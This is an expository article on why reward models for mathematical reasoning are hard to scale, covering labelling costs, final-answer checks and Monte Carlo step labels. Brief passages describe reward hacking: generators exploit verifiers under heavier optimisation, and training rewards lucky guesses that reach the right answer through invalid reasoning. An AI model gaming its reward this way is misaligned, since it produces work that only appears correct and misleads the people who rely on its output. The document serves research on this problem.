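# Why reward models for mathematical reasoning are hard to scale

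## What is a reward model for mathematics, and what does scaling one involve?

A reward model takes a problem and one or more proposed solutions and returns a score or a preference. In mathematics, the solutions usually come from a language model, called the generator, which writes out its reasoning step by step and ends with an answer. A single wrong step can ruin a long solution, and the same generator will often solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Developers therefore sample many attempts and use the reward model to pick the best one, or use it to train the generator to produce better solutions more often.

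In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained an early reward model for mathematics, then called a "verifier", on grade-school word problems. They used it to choose among 100 solutions to each test problem, which improved results about as much as making the model that generated the solutions 30 times larger would have. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLaMA-Berry*, their paper on a system for olympiad-level problems, that reward models for mathematics are hard to scale. Judging that claim requires being clear about what a reward model does with a solution and what "scaling" means.

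### One problem, three solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use the following problem to illustrate how people label solutions. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a generator writes three solutions:

- The correct solution calls the numerator x, writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, expands this to 5x = 6x − 14 and concludes that x = 14.
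- The wrong-answer solution starts from the same equation but expands it to 5x = 6x − 7, and concludes that x = 7.
- The lucky solution writes the fraction as 2k/5k, takes k to be 7 because 7 is the number in the question, and concludes that the numerator is 14.

The guess in the lucky solution works only because 3 × 2 happens to exceed 5 by exactly 1. Had the problem said 4 times the numerator, the right answer would be 14/3 and the same guess would still give 14. With invented scores, three ways of judging these solutions might come out like this:

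| Solution | Final-answer check | Outcome reward model | Process reward model, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | pass | 0.93 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 |
| Wrong answer | fail | 0.12 | 0.98, 0.06, 0.05 |
| Lucky | pass | 0.85 | 0.98, 0.10, 0.08 |

A final-answer check is a program or model that compares a solution's final answer with a known correct answer. For whole numbers, exact text matching is enough. Zhang and colleagues also accept an answer if it agrees numerically with the known one to within a millionth, or if a symbolic algebra program simplifies the difference between the two to zero. The check cannot be used on a problem whose answer is unknown. It also cannot grade a proof, because that requires judging the argument itself.

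An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each correct or wrong based on its final answer, and trained the model to predict the label from the solution's text. For a label y (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and a score r between 0 and 1, the usual training loss is −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], which is largest when r is far from y. After training, the model can score solutions without an answer key.

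Its score for the lucky solution is hard to predict. The training labels count such solutions as correct, so a score of 0.85 would not be surprising. But in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that their outcome reward models' scores agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels used in training. They cautioned that this may be specific to their dataset of grade-school problems.

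A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the problem and the steps before it. Lightman and colleagues had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that are valid but misleading or unhelpful. To compare whole solutions, they multiplied the step scores and treated the product as the probability that every step is correct. For the solutions in the table, the product is about 0.91 for the correct one and less than 0.01 for the other two.

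Lucky solutions are fairly common. Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter generator by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, then asked people to read the solutions that reached the right answer. On average, the readers found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of these solutions. They often disagreed. Both readers reported an error in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%.

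### Choosing a solution and training a generator

In best-of-N selection, a system samples N solutions to one problem and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Only which solution comes first matters, so scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 lead to the same choice as 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that a reward model that ranks solutions perfectly is always optimal for this purpose. Lightman and colleagues evaluated their reward models this way, and their best process reward model selected a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. They checked only the final answers, so a solution that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning counted as a success.

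One common variant does depend on the size of the scores. Uesato and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions that shared a final answer and chose the answer with the largest total. This cut the error rate by about one percentage point compared with choosing the highest-scoring solution.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, making high-scoring solutions more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A popular recipe, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the generator writes a group of solutions and each one receives a score. The training program then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation:

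advantage of solution i = (score of i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A solution's advantage determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of each of its tokens, and how strongly. The calculation uses every solution in the group, so an inaccurate score on any of them does some harm to training.

Many systems use a final-answer check as the reward, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The three solutions above then get rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and their advantages are about +0.71 for the correct solution, −1.41 for the wrong answer and +0.71 for the lucky guess. Training therefore reinforces the lucky guess as strongly as the valid algebra. If all the solutions in a group pass, or all fail, every score equals the mean and the group provides no signal. The training method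 in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect solution.

A learned reward model can have a milder form of the same problem when its scores are in the right order but nearly equal. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, which measures how spread out the scores of the generator's likely outputs are. To test this, they took the ground-truth reward from their experiments, squeezed its scores together without changing their order, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the result. The model improved more slowly than it did under less accurate reward models, the best of which correctly ordered only 66% of pairs of the generator's own outputs. The less accurate reward models had this advantage only early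 in training, since gains under an inaccurate reward model level off sooner and can reverse.

These experiments used general chat prompts, and the theorem covers the plain objective, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the score differences within a group all shrink by the same factor, that division restores them. But it cannot separate tied scores, and it amplifies the noise in scores that are nearly tied.

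Some reinforcement learning methods only need the reward model to rank samples. For example, Uesato and colleagues used expert iteration, which amounts to best-of-N selection plus a training step. The reward model picked the best of 96 samples, and the generator then learned to imitate it.

### Four senses of scaling

"Scaling a reward model" can mean training it on more labels, applying it to harder problems, using it to score the output of stronger generators, or optimising harder against its score. A reward model may perform well under one of these changes and badly under another.

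The most familiar way to scale a reward model is to train it on more labels. Uesato and colleagues collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions; a year later Lightman and colleagues released about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. Cobbe and colleagues found that their verifier didn't help when the training set was small but helped a lot once it was large enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports results for reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and judged by a separate "gold" reward. The best gain from optimising against them rises linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data adds less than the one before.

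Harder problems put a reward model outside the range of its training data. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that many existing reward models still struggle when the difficulty or domain of the problems shifts. Raw success rates are a poor measure of this effect because they also depend on the generator, and a reward model cannot select a correct solution that the generator never wrote. When the process reward model of Lightman and colleagues was used to choose among 100 samples, the chosen answer was right on 86.7% of questions from a school calculus exam and 53.2% of questions from the AMC competitions. The generator was also weaker on the competition questions, where its most frequent answer was right only 32.8% of the time.

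A stronger generator changes the kind of mistake a reward model has to catch. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They took this as a hint that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the mathematics thoroughly. Such cues may work when wrong solutions look bad, but they should be less useful when a wrong solution is fluent, well organised and mistaken in a single line.

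The remaining sense of scaling is optimising more against the score, through a larger N or a longer training run. This risks reward hacking, where the reward model's score rises but the mathematics doesn't improve. When Cobbe and colleagues tested a 6-billion-parameter model, results improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined, probably because a wider search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same pattern, a gap between the reward model's score and a gold score, under both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning.

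Reinforcement learning also mixes two of these senses, because the generator changes during optimisation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes how the generator moves steadily away from the solutions in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

### What LLaMA-Berry claims

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues briefly note that outcome and process reward models both assign scalar scores, and that reliable labelled data for training them remains hard to obtain. They add that scoring standards can vary significantly because each problem has its own characteristics. This variation, they write, "complicates the scaling of reward models" and makes it harder for them to capture "local preference relations between solutions", meaning which of two solutions to the same problem is better.

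Zhang and colleagues treat scarce labels as a separate difficulty. They mention scaling in connection with varied standards, and present the poor grasp of preferences as a result of that variation. Later in the paper, they suggest that absolute scores, which are given to one solution without sight of the others, are volatile and may fall short when the differences between solutions are subtle. They never say which sense of scaling they mean. Scarce labels most directly affect the size of the training set, while varied standards most directly affect the move to harder and more diverse problems.

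All of this motivates their own method, in which a model compares solutions in pairs and a voting rule turns the comparisons into a ranking. No experiment in the paper isolates any of the three parts. The closest is an ablation, a test that removes one component. With the pairwise reward model, the system solved 8 of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American invitational competition. When the generator rated its own solutions instead, the system solved 2. That swap changes the model, its training and the form of the judgement together. The paper doesn't test a reward model trained on the same data to give individual scores, which would have been the useful comparison. The method also depends on labels, since its roughly 7.8 million training pairs come from two existing labelled datasets, one of them the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues.

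Later work therefore has to test the claim, and each part needs different evidence. For labels, an experiment should keep the problems and the base model fixed and vary only the source of the labels. If automatic labels, such as Monte Carlo labels estimated from sampled continuations of a step, produce equally good reward models for hard problems and proofs, then label scarcity matters much less than Zhang and colleagues supposed. A gap in quality that widens as problems get harder would support their claim.

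Scoring standards may vary between problems in ways that one general instruction doesn't cover. They do if graders, whether people or language models, agree with experts far more when given a marking scheme written for the particular problem. If the general instruction works about as well, this obstacle is small.

The claim about preferences needs the most careful test, because a reward model can look accurate over a large set of problems when its scores only track which problems are easy, even if it misorders the solutions to each one. Two results together would support the claim: individual scores do well across problems but badly within them, and a pairwise model with the same base model, data and computing budget orders the same solutions better. The claim would be weaker if more data or a different training loss let individual scores catch up.

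## Why do reliable labels cost so much?

A final-answer check can label solutions automatically, but judging whether the reasoning is valid takes a competent reader. Someone with some training can judge a solution to a school problem fairly quickly, but an olympiad proof takes an expert, often for more than an hour, and experts still miss errors.

### What a labeller does

To label steps, a person reads the solution in order and decides whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. In the fraction problem above, this means multiplying out 2(3x − 7) to check whether 5x = 6x − 14 is right.

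A single step in an olympiad solution can require many checks. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked experts to label every step of solutions to recent competition problems. The labeller checks the calculations in a step and then its logic. If the step uses a theorem, the labeller has to confirm that all the theorem's conditions hold and that the solution applies its conclusion correctly. If the solution claims that a second case works like the first, the labeller has to check that it does. If the solution leaves out a case, there is no line about that case to mark, so the labeller marks the step that draws the conclusion as wrong, along with any later step that relies on it.

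Grading a proof means judging the whole argument. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked human graders to mark each proof correct or incorrect and explain why in writing. A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points in ordinary olympiad marking. Graders could forgive small, easily fixed errors, but not a step wrongly described as trivial.

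One of their examples shows how small a fatal error can be. The model DeepSeek-R1 tried to prove that a certain expression is at least 2 when a, b and c are positive numbers whose product is 1. It showed that the expression is at least 3 − S/3, where S is the sum of the cube roots of a, b and c, and that S is at least 3. It then concluded that the expression is at least 2. But 3 − S/3 gets smaller as S grows, so the argument only shows that the expression is at least some number no greater than 2. The claim is true, which makes the error easier to miss.

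Longer solutions take more work to label because a step can rely on anything established earlier. Harder problems also take more work because fewer steps are routine and there are often several valid approaches. A reference solution shows only one approach, so when the generator takes another, the labeller has to work out whether it can succeed. Reading only the opening doesn't help much, since the errors that Pandit and colleagues' experts found tended to appear after a few correct steps.

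### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 step labels, in 2023. They had collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, but excluded about a quarter of the labels because they were only for quality control or because the labeller could not complete the task. The remaining labels cover 12,000 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems.

The labellers worked through Scale, a data-labelling company. Before the main phase, each had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Further test questions in every round let the researchers remove people whose work got worse. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because a reference solution might have biased them towards one approach.

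The labeling instructions required each step to be both correct and easy to verify, so the labels reflect good mathematical writing as well as correctness. A true statement could get a negative label if it rested on a calculation too large to check easily.

At first, labellers judged several possible next steps at each point and wrote their own when all the candidates were bad. This was slow, and they spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. After about 40,000 labels, the researchers switched to showing them complete solutions and ending the task at the first negative step.

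*Let's Verify Step by Step* also selected which solutions to label. In each of ten rounds, it looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which ended in a wrong answer but got a high score from the current reward model. The model must have scored at least one step wrongly in every such solution, so a human label was likely to be useful for training. Only 13.2% of the solutions labelled in this phase reached the correct answer, although 74.1% of their labelled steps were correct.

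Cost limited what Lightman and colleagues could learn from collecting human labels. They considered it infeasible to repeat the collection with other ways of choosing solutions, so they later compared these methods using a large reward model in place of the human labellers.

### Expert-labelled proofs

More recent datasets cover harder problems and are far smaller. Besides Hard2Verify and the Open Proof Corpus, they include IMO-GradingBench, from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* by Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), and ProofBench, from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* by Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025).

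| Dataset | Built by | Solutions | Labellers | Control of label quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Lightman and colleagues | about 75,000, by step | Scale's labellers, after a screening test | 75% agreement with researchers' labels required at entry |
| Hard2Verify | Pandit and colleagues | 200, by step | 52 people, 35 with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field | three rounds of review for every solution |
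| Open Proof Corpus | Dekoninck and colleagues | 5,062, correct or incorrect | 13 former olympiad contestants | about 10% marked twice; 90.4% agreement |
| IMO-GradingBench | Luong and colleagues | 1,000, marked 0 to 7 | human experts | marks grouped into four categories to reduce noise |
| ProofBench | Ma and colleagues | 435, marked 0 to 7 | five people with Putnam-level or national olympiad experience | 41% marked more than once; 87.5% agreement within one point |

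Hard2Verify reports the time involved in the most detail. A solution took an average of 90 minutes to label and another 63 to review, and some took up to four hours. For 200 solutions this comes to 510 hours, which fits the reported total of more than 500. The experts had official solutions and could use the internet, computer algebra and language models.

Those hours produced 1,860 step labels, so each label took about 16 minutes. Most of that time went into checking the content of each step and repeating the reviews. Solutions in Hard2Verify don't have more steps to label than those in PRM800K, with about 9 labelled steps per solution compared with about 11. At 16 minutes per label, a dataset the size of PRM800K would take roughly 220,000 hours, or 110 years of full-time work for one person.

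The Open Proof Corpus was much quicker to build. Its 13 graders finished in four weeks. Even if each had worked 40 hours a week, they would have averaged about 22 minutes per grading. They gave one verdict per proof, and most proofs had only one grader. Some of the problems were also easier, including those from national competitions, where the best generator proved about nine in ten correctly.

Dekoninck and colleagues also designed the process to save time. Partway through, they began using the language model o4-mini to summarize each proof for graders and list possible flaws, without giving a verdict. Graders said that this made them faster and more accurate. The summaries could have biased graders towards the model's opinion, but the rate at which graders agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts didn't change significantly after the summaries were introduced.

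IMO-GradingBench came out of Google DeepMind's preparation for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), during which experts marked the work of many internal models. Its 1,000 solutions cover only 30 problems. Luong and colleagues also compare human and automatic marks for 170 internal systems on the same problems. If every system attempted all 30, the experts marked about 5,100 solutions. Luong and colleagues had a large company's resources, yet they still describe such experts as "both costly and difficult to source".

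### How often labellers agree

When two graders of the Open Proof Corpus marked the same proof, they gave the same verdict 90.4% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues use this to estimate how often a single grader is wrong. If each grader errs independently with probability p, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p ≈ 0.05

An error rate of 5% is low for such difficult work, but the calculation assumes that the two graders err independently. A well-hidden flaw is likely to fool both of them, and those cases are counted as agreement. If both graders were wrong about the same 3% of the proofs, the same 90.4% agreement would imply an individual error rate of nearly 8%.

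Most disagreements between graders arose because one had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them. Suppose, as a simplification, that every disagreement had this cause and that graders overlook errors independently. Given that 43% of the proofs in the corpus are labelled "correct", a single grader would then pass about 8% of flawed proofs, and about one in eight of the proofs labelled correct would be flawed. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to accept some of the subtle errors that are most important to catch.

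Noisy labels also limit how well anyone can measure a reward model. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model would score about 95% when tested against them, so differences of a point or two between strong reward models mean little.

More readers can reduce the noise but add to the cost. The reviews in Hard2Verify increased the time per solution by 70%. Luong and colleagues instead grouped the marks from 0 to 7 into four categories, which hides small disagreements but also discards information about partly correct proofs.

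### What one training step would cost

ProofBench gives a sense of how large a dataset human graders can mark. It has 435 proofs, and graders marked about 178 of them (41%) more than once, for a total of at least 613 gradings.

A reinforcement-learning step that uses 128 problems with 16 solutions to each needs 2,048 scores. The hours of grading depend on the time per proof. The table below uses 20 minutes, a little less than the full-time estimate for the Open Proof Corpus, and 90 minutes, the average for a first labelling in Hard2Verify.

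| | Gradings | Hours at 20 minutes each | Hours at 90 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofBench | 613 | 204 | 920 |
| One training step | 2,048 | 683 | 3,072 |
| 100 training steps | 204,800 | 68,267 | 307,200 |

Labelling the solutions used in 100 training steps would take one person between 34 and 154 years, at 2,000 working hours a year. The four expert-labelled datasets together contain 6,697 solutions, about enough for three steps.

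Developers use human labels to train a reward model, which then scores all other solutions. Each label stands in for a very large number of solutions that no person will read, so a gap or a consistent mistake in the labels can affect all of their scores.

### Why labels age

Labels describe the mistakes of the generators that wrote the solutions. Every solution in PRM800K came from a single generator based on GPT-4. A newer generator no longer makes many of the old mistakes, and the labelled data may contain few examples of the mistakes it does make.

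Some mistakes are specific to one model. In more than 15 solutions in the Open Proof Corpus, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited geometry problem G8 from the 2004 IMO shortlist, often in problems unrelated to geometry. It tended to do this when the argument was stuck. None of the other five generators did it, so a reward model trained only on labels for their proofs would have no examples of this mistake.

Generators can change while people are labelling. Dekoninck and colleagues replaced Grok 3 Mini with a new version of DeepSeek-R1 partway through their four weeks of labelling. They also needed both correct and incorrect proofs, so they wanted problems that generators solved about half the time. When generators reached about 65% on national competitions, the researchers added more problems from international ones. The corpus contains no proofs by GPT-5 or Grok 4, which came out after it was built.

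The closest thing to a measurement of ageing comes from Pandit and colleagues, who tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model from early 2025, on Hard2Verify. This benchmark contains solutions by three newer generators (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4). The reward model had to find the first wrong step in each solution or report that there was none. Its score, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, was 37.3, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark with weaker generators. When judging individual steps, it accepted 89.5% of the correct ones but caught only 22.1% of the wrong ones.

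Ageing is only one possible cause of this drop. Hard2Verify has harder problems than ProcessBench, and 78.5% of its solutions answer open-ended questions, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench. Its labellers also counted poorly justified steps as wrong. Isolating the generator's effect would require the same people to label solutions to the same problems from old and new generators.

### Would a small, well-chosen set be enough?

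A reward model might need only a few thousand good labels, in which case the cost of labelling would matter much less. Dekoninck and colleagues found some support for this when they trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to grade proofs. They used 1,733 human-marked proofs and rewarded the model when its verdict matched the human one. Its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8% on 292 proofs of new problems from the same kinds of competition.

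The benefit shrank on less familiar material. On 560 proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 75.0%, and each figure has a margin of error of more than 3.5 points. With a majority vote over five verdicts, the gain was somewhat larger, from 72.4% to 77.0%. Dekoninck and colleagues regard this as a notable improvement, but it is only about a quarter of the gain on familiar problems. A small set seems to work well for problems that resemble it, so new types of problem would still need their own labels.

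Choosing which solutions to label can get more out of a labelling budget. Lightman and colleagues tested this by training a small reward model on one solution per problem, then using the model to score 1,000 more solutions per problem. Of the solutions they selected for labelling, four fifths were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and the rest were the highest-scoring of those that remained. They estimated that this was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random.

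That saving may not carry over fully to human labelling. In this experiment the large reward model supplied the labels, and each label took the same amount of computation however well hidden the error was. A convincing wrong solution probably takes a person longer to read than one with an obvious mistake, and is easier to mislabel. Labelling 2.6 times fewer solutions could therefore reduce the hours of work by much less than a factor of 2.6.

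The method's largest selected set, with 200 of the 1,000 solutions per problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because the selection was no longer diverse enough. Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining the small reward model as labels came in, which should keep the selection up to date, but the process was unstable and the resulting reward models were no better.

Convincing but wrong solutions are harder to find when the problem asks for a proof. Finding them relies on a final-answer check, which many proof problems don't allow because they have no final answer. A reward model can still pick out the most convincing proofs, but an expert then has to read them to find the ones with errors.

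## How far can known final answers replace human labels?

Problems with known answers make labels less scarce, because a program can label any number of solutions as right or wrong at almost no cost. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that this allows training on large numbers of solutions without a person inspecting each one. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen team collected about 500,000 such problems and sampled six to eight solutions to each. This produced at least 3 million solutions, about 600 times as many as the Open Proof Corpus contains.

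Checking final answers can replace only part of what human labellers do. Many answers are hard for a program to check, the checks make mistakes, and a right answer is weak evidence that the steps leading to it were sound. Labels are therefore scarce even for some problems with known answers, as well as for proofs and other problems without a checkable answer.

### How reliable is the check?

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in a set of real exam questions had a single numerical answer that simple rules could verify. Other reference answers cover several sub-questions or mix the result with an explanation. Reference answers to the high-school problems that Su and colleagues used for training averaged 53.9 words, compared with 1.3 words in MATH. Benchmarks like MATH therefore make mathematics look easier to check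 than it is.

For longer answers, a language model can compare the end of a solution with the reference answer. When Su and colleagues had two large models do this, the models agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 for mathematics (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But both models could accept the same wrong answer, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right. The choice of checker also affected training, with a generator reaching 62.7% on the mathematics test when trained on a 72-billion-parameter model's verdicts and 58.8% when trained on a 7-billion-parameter model's. The larger model also marked the test, which may account for some of the difference.

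Rule-based checks make mistakes even on short answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* describes such a check as a program that extracts text, normalises it and compares it with a reference, and any of these steps can go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that an exact-match check rejected 0.028672 when the reference answer was 448/15625, which is the same number. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports similar trouble with units, since a rule may not recognise "3 hours" when the reference expresses the time differently. *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrongly rejected answers to ordinary words in the solution's answer or in the reference.

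On 500 problems from MATH, the rule-based check in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language model used for the same check wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. It even accepted a solution in which the generator had miscopied the sum it had to compute and left its answer box empty. These error counts are far from the close agreement that Su and colleagues found, so replacing rules with a language model is not a safe default.

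Developers can find and fix many of these errors without human labels. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) proposes rewriting a reference answer without changing its meaning and testing whether the check still accepts it. *TinyV* adds a second checker to recover correct answers that the rules reject. Better matching can make judgments of final answers nearly perfect, but it can't detect bad reasoning behind a right answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that whether accepting such a solution counts as a checking error depends on what the label is supposed to mean. It is an error if the label should reflect valid reasoning.

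Lucky solutions like the one to the fraction problem become more common as problems get harder. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues asked people to read solutions with the right answer to four sets of problems, from grade-school to olympiad level. The share of these solutions with a wrong step grew with difficulty.

A wrong final answer also doesn't show which step went wrong. In the convincing wrong solutions that Lightman and colleagues selected for PRM800K, most of the labelled steps were correct, so marking every step of a failed solution as wrong would mislabel most steps.

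### Monte Carlo labels

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to get step labels from final answers without human labellers. The idea is that a correct step should leave the problem solvable, so a generator that continues from it should sometimes reach the known answer. The procedure is:

1. Sample a solution to a problem with a known answer and split it into steps.
2. Keep the solution up to a given step and delete the rest.
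3. Have a language model, the completion model, write several independent continuations from that point.
4. Compare the final answer of each continuation with the known answer, and turn the number of matches into a label.

The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. The hard label is "correct" if at least one continuation reaches it and "wrong" if none does.

The wrong solution to the fraction problem expands the equation to 5x = 6x − 7. If five of eight continuations from this step reach x = 7, while the other three correct the expansion and reach 14, the wrong step gets a soft label of 3/8 = 0.375 and a hard label of "correct".

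A correct step in a hard problem might be a clever substitution from which the completion model reaches the correct answer only 10% of the time. All eight continuations from such a step will fail about 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the step will then get the hard label "wrong".

If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the probability that all K fail is (1 − p)ᴷ:

| Chance that one continuation succeeds | Labelled "wrong" with 8 continuations | Labelled "wrong" with 32 continuations |
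|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 19% |
| 10% | 43% | 3% |
| 30% | 6% | less than 0.1% |

This formula does not depend on whether the step is correct. With 32 continuations, the clever substitution is almost always labeled "correct", as it should be, but so is any wrong step from which the completion model recovers 10% of the time. A stronger completion model likewise finishes more of the hard but correct solutions and repairs more of the wrong ones.

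Zhang, Zheng and colleagues explain this by distinguishing process reward models, which judge whether each step is correct, from value models, which predict whether a solution will eventually reach the right answer. Monte Carlo labels measure the chance of eventual success, so a reward model trained on them learns something closer to a value model.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. With each of seven completion models, the labels matched the human ones only 61.0% to 66.5% of the time. Among the three general-purpose models, agreement rose little with size, from 61.0% with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters to 63.1% with 32 billion.

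Monte Carlo labels also take a lot of computation, though they don't take experts' time. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 continuations. Continuations from later steps are shorter, so if all steps have the same length, the 80 contain about as much text as 36 full solutions. Xie and colleagues labelled about a million steps in 128,000 solutions, which implies roughly 8 million continuations.

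Tree search can reduce the number of continuations. A search program stores partial solutions as branches of a tree, so that a continuation sampled for one step also provides evidence about the steps that follow it. The program can also search for the first error by testing the middle of the solution, then moving to the half that should contain the error. For ten steps this takes about four tests, or 32 continuations instead of 80. But this method assumes that continuations fail after a wrong step and succeed after a correct one, so both kinds of labelling error still affect it. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, note that tree-search labelling still depends heavily on repeated sampling.

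Step labels derived from known final answers can be useful despite their flaws. When *Math-Shepherd* trained Mistral-7B with step rewards from its reward model, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on the grade-school benchmark GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using the reward model to select among the trained model's solutions raised accuracy further, to 89.1% and 43.5%. These figures measure final-answer accuracy, so they don't show whether the reward model could find wrong steps.

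### The Qwen experiments

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested both abilities. For the 500,000 problems described above, they sampled eight continuations from every step, then trained one 7-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting hard labels and another on soft labels. They discarded all steps after the first one labelled wrong. For comparison, they trained the same base model on PRM800K.

The first test was best-of-8 selection on seven benchmarks, with solutions from a 7-billion-parameter generator. None of the reward models beat majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model. Majority voting averaged 66.2%, compared with 65.5% for the reward model trained on hard Monte Carlo labels, 64.4% for the one trained on soft labels and 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. A perfect selector would have reached 74.7%.

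The other test was ProcessBench. As in Hard2Verify, a reward model has to find the first wrong step and is scored by F1, which is zero for a model that accepts every solution. The reward model trained on human labels averaged 56.5, while both of those trained on Monte Carlo labels averaged 40.2.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also compared Monte Carlo labels with the verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter language model on the same 860,000 training samples. They included the published Math-Shepherd dataset and PRM800K in the comparison. The last four columns of the table show F1 on the parts of ProcessBench, which range from grade-school problems in GSM8K to olympiad-level problems in OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

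| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen | 860,000 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Language model, Qwen | 860,000 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

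On grade-school problems, the reward model trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels did better than the one trained on human labels. It was about 15 points behind on MATH and about 31 behind on OlympiadBench. This pattern would support the claim in *LLaMA-Berry*, since the automatic labels fall short mainly on hard problems. The human labels did better on olympiad problems even though they all came from MATH problems.

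The comparison with human labels isn't fully controlled, because PRM800K has different problems, and its solutions come from a different generator. The comparison between Monte Carlo labels and the language model's verdicts uses the same solutions for both, and Monte Carlo labels were again better on GSM8K and much worse on olympiad problems.

The errors on hard problems are consistent with the 43% calculation above. On OlympiadBench, the reward model trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels accepted only 41.3% of the correct solutions, compared with 87.3% for the one trained on human labels. It seems to have learned to treat difficult steps as wrong. The reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd data had the opposite problem. It accepted 93.8% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones.

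The best-of-8 averages give nearly the reverse order, with Qwen's Monte Carlo labels first and human labels close to last. The differences are small, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the test is biased. Best-of-8 selection counts a solution as a success if it reaches the right answer through a wrong step, so a reward model that correctly rejects such solutions can score lower. ProcessBench includes 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. A reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd data located the error in 1.2% of them, and one trained on PRM800K located it in 28.2%.

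Several published process reward models also seem to have shifted towards scoring only the final answer. For four of them, including the original Math-Shepherd model, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. A product of step scores depends heavily on the lowest one, so these models often work much like outcome reward models.

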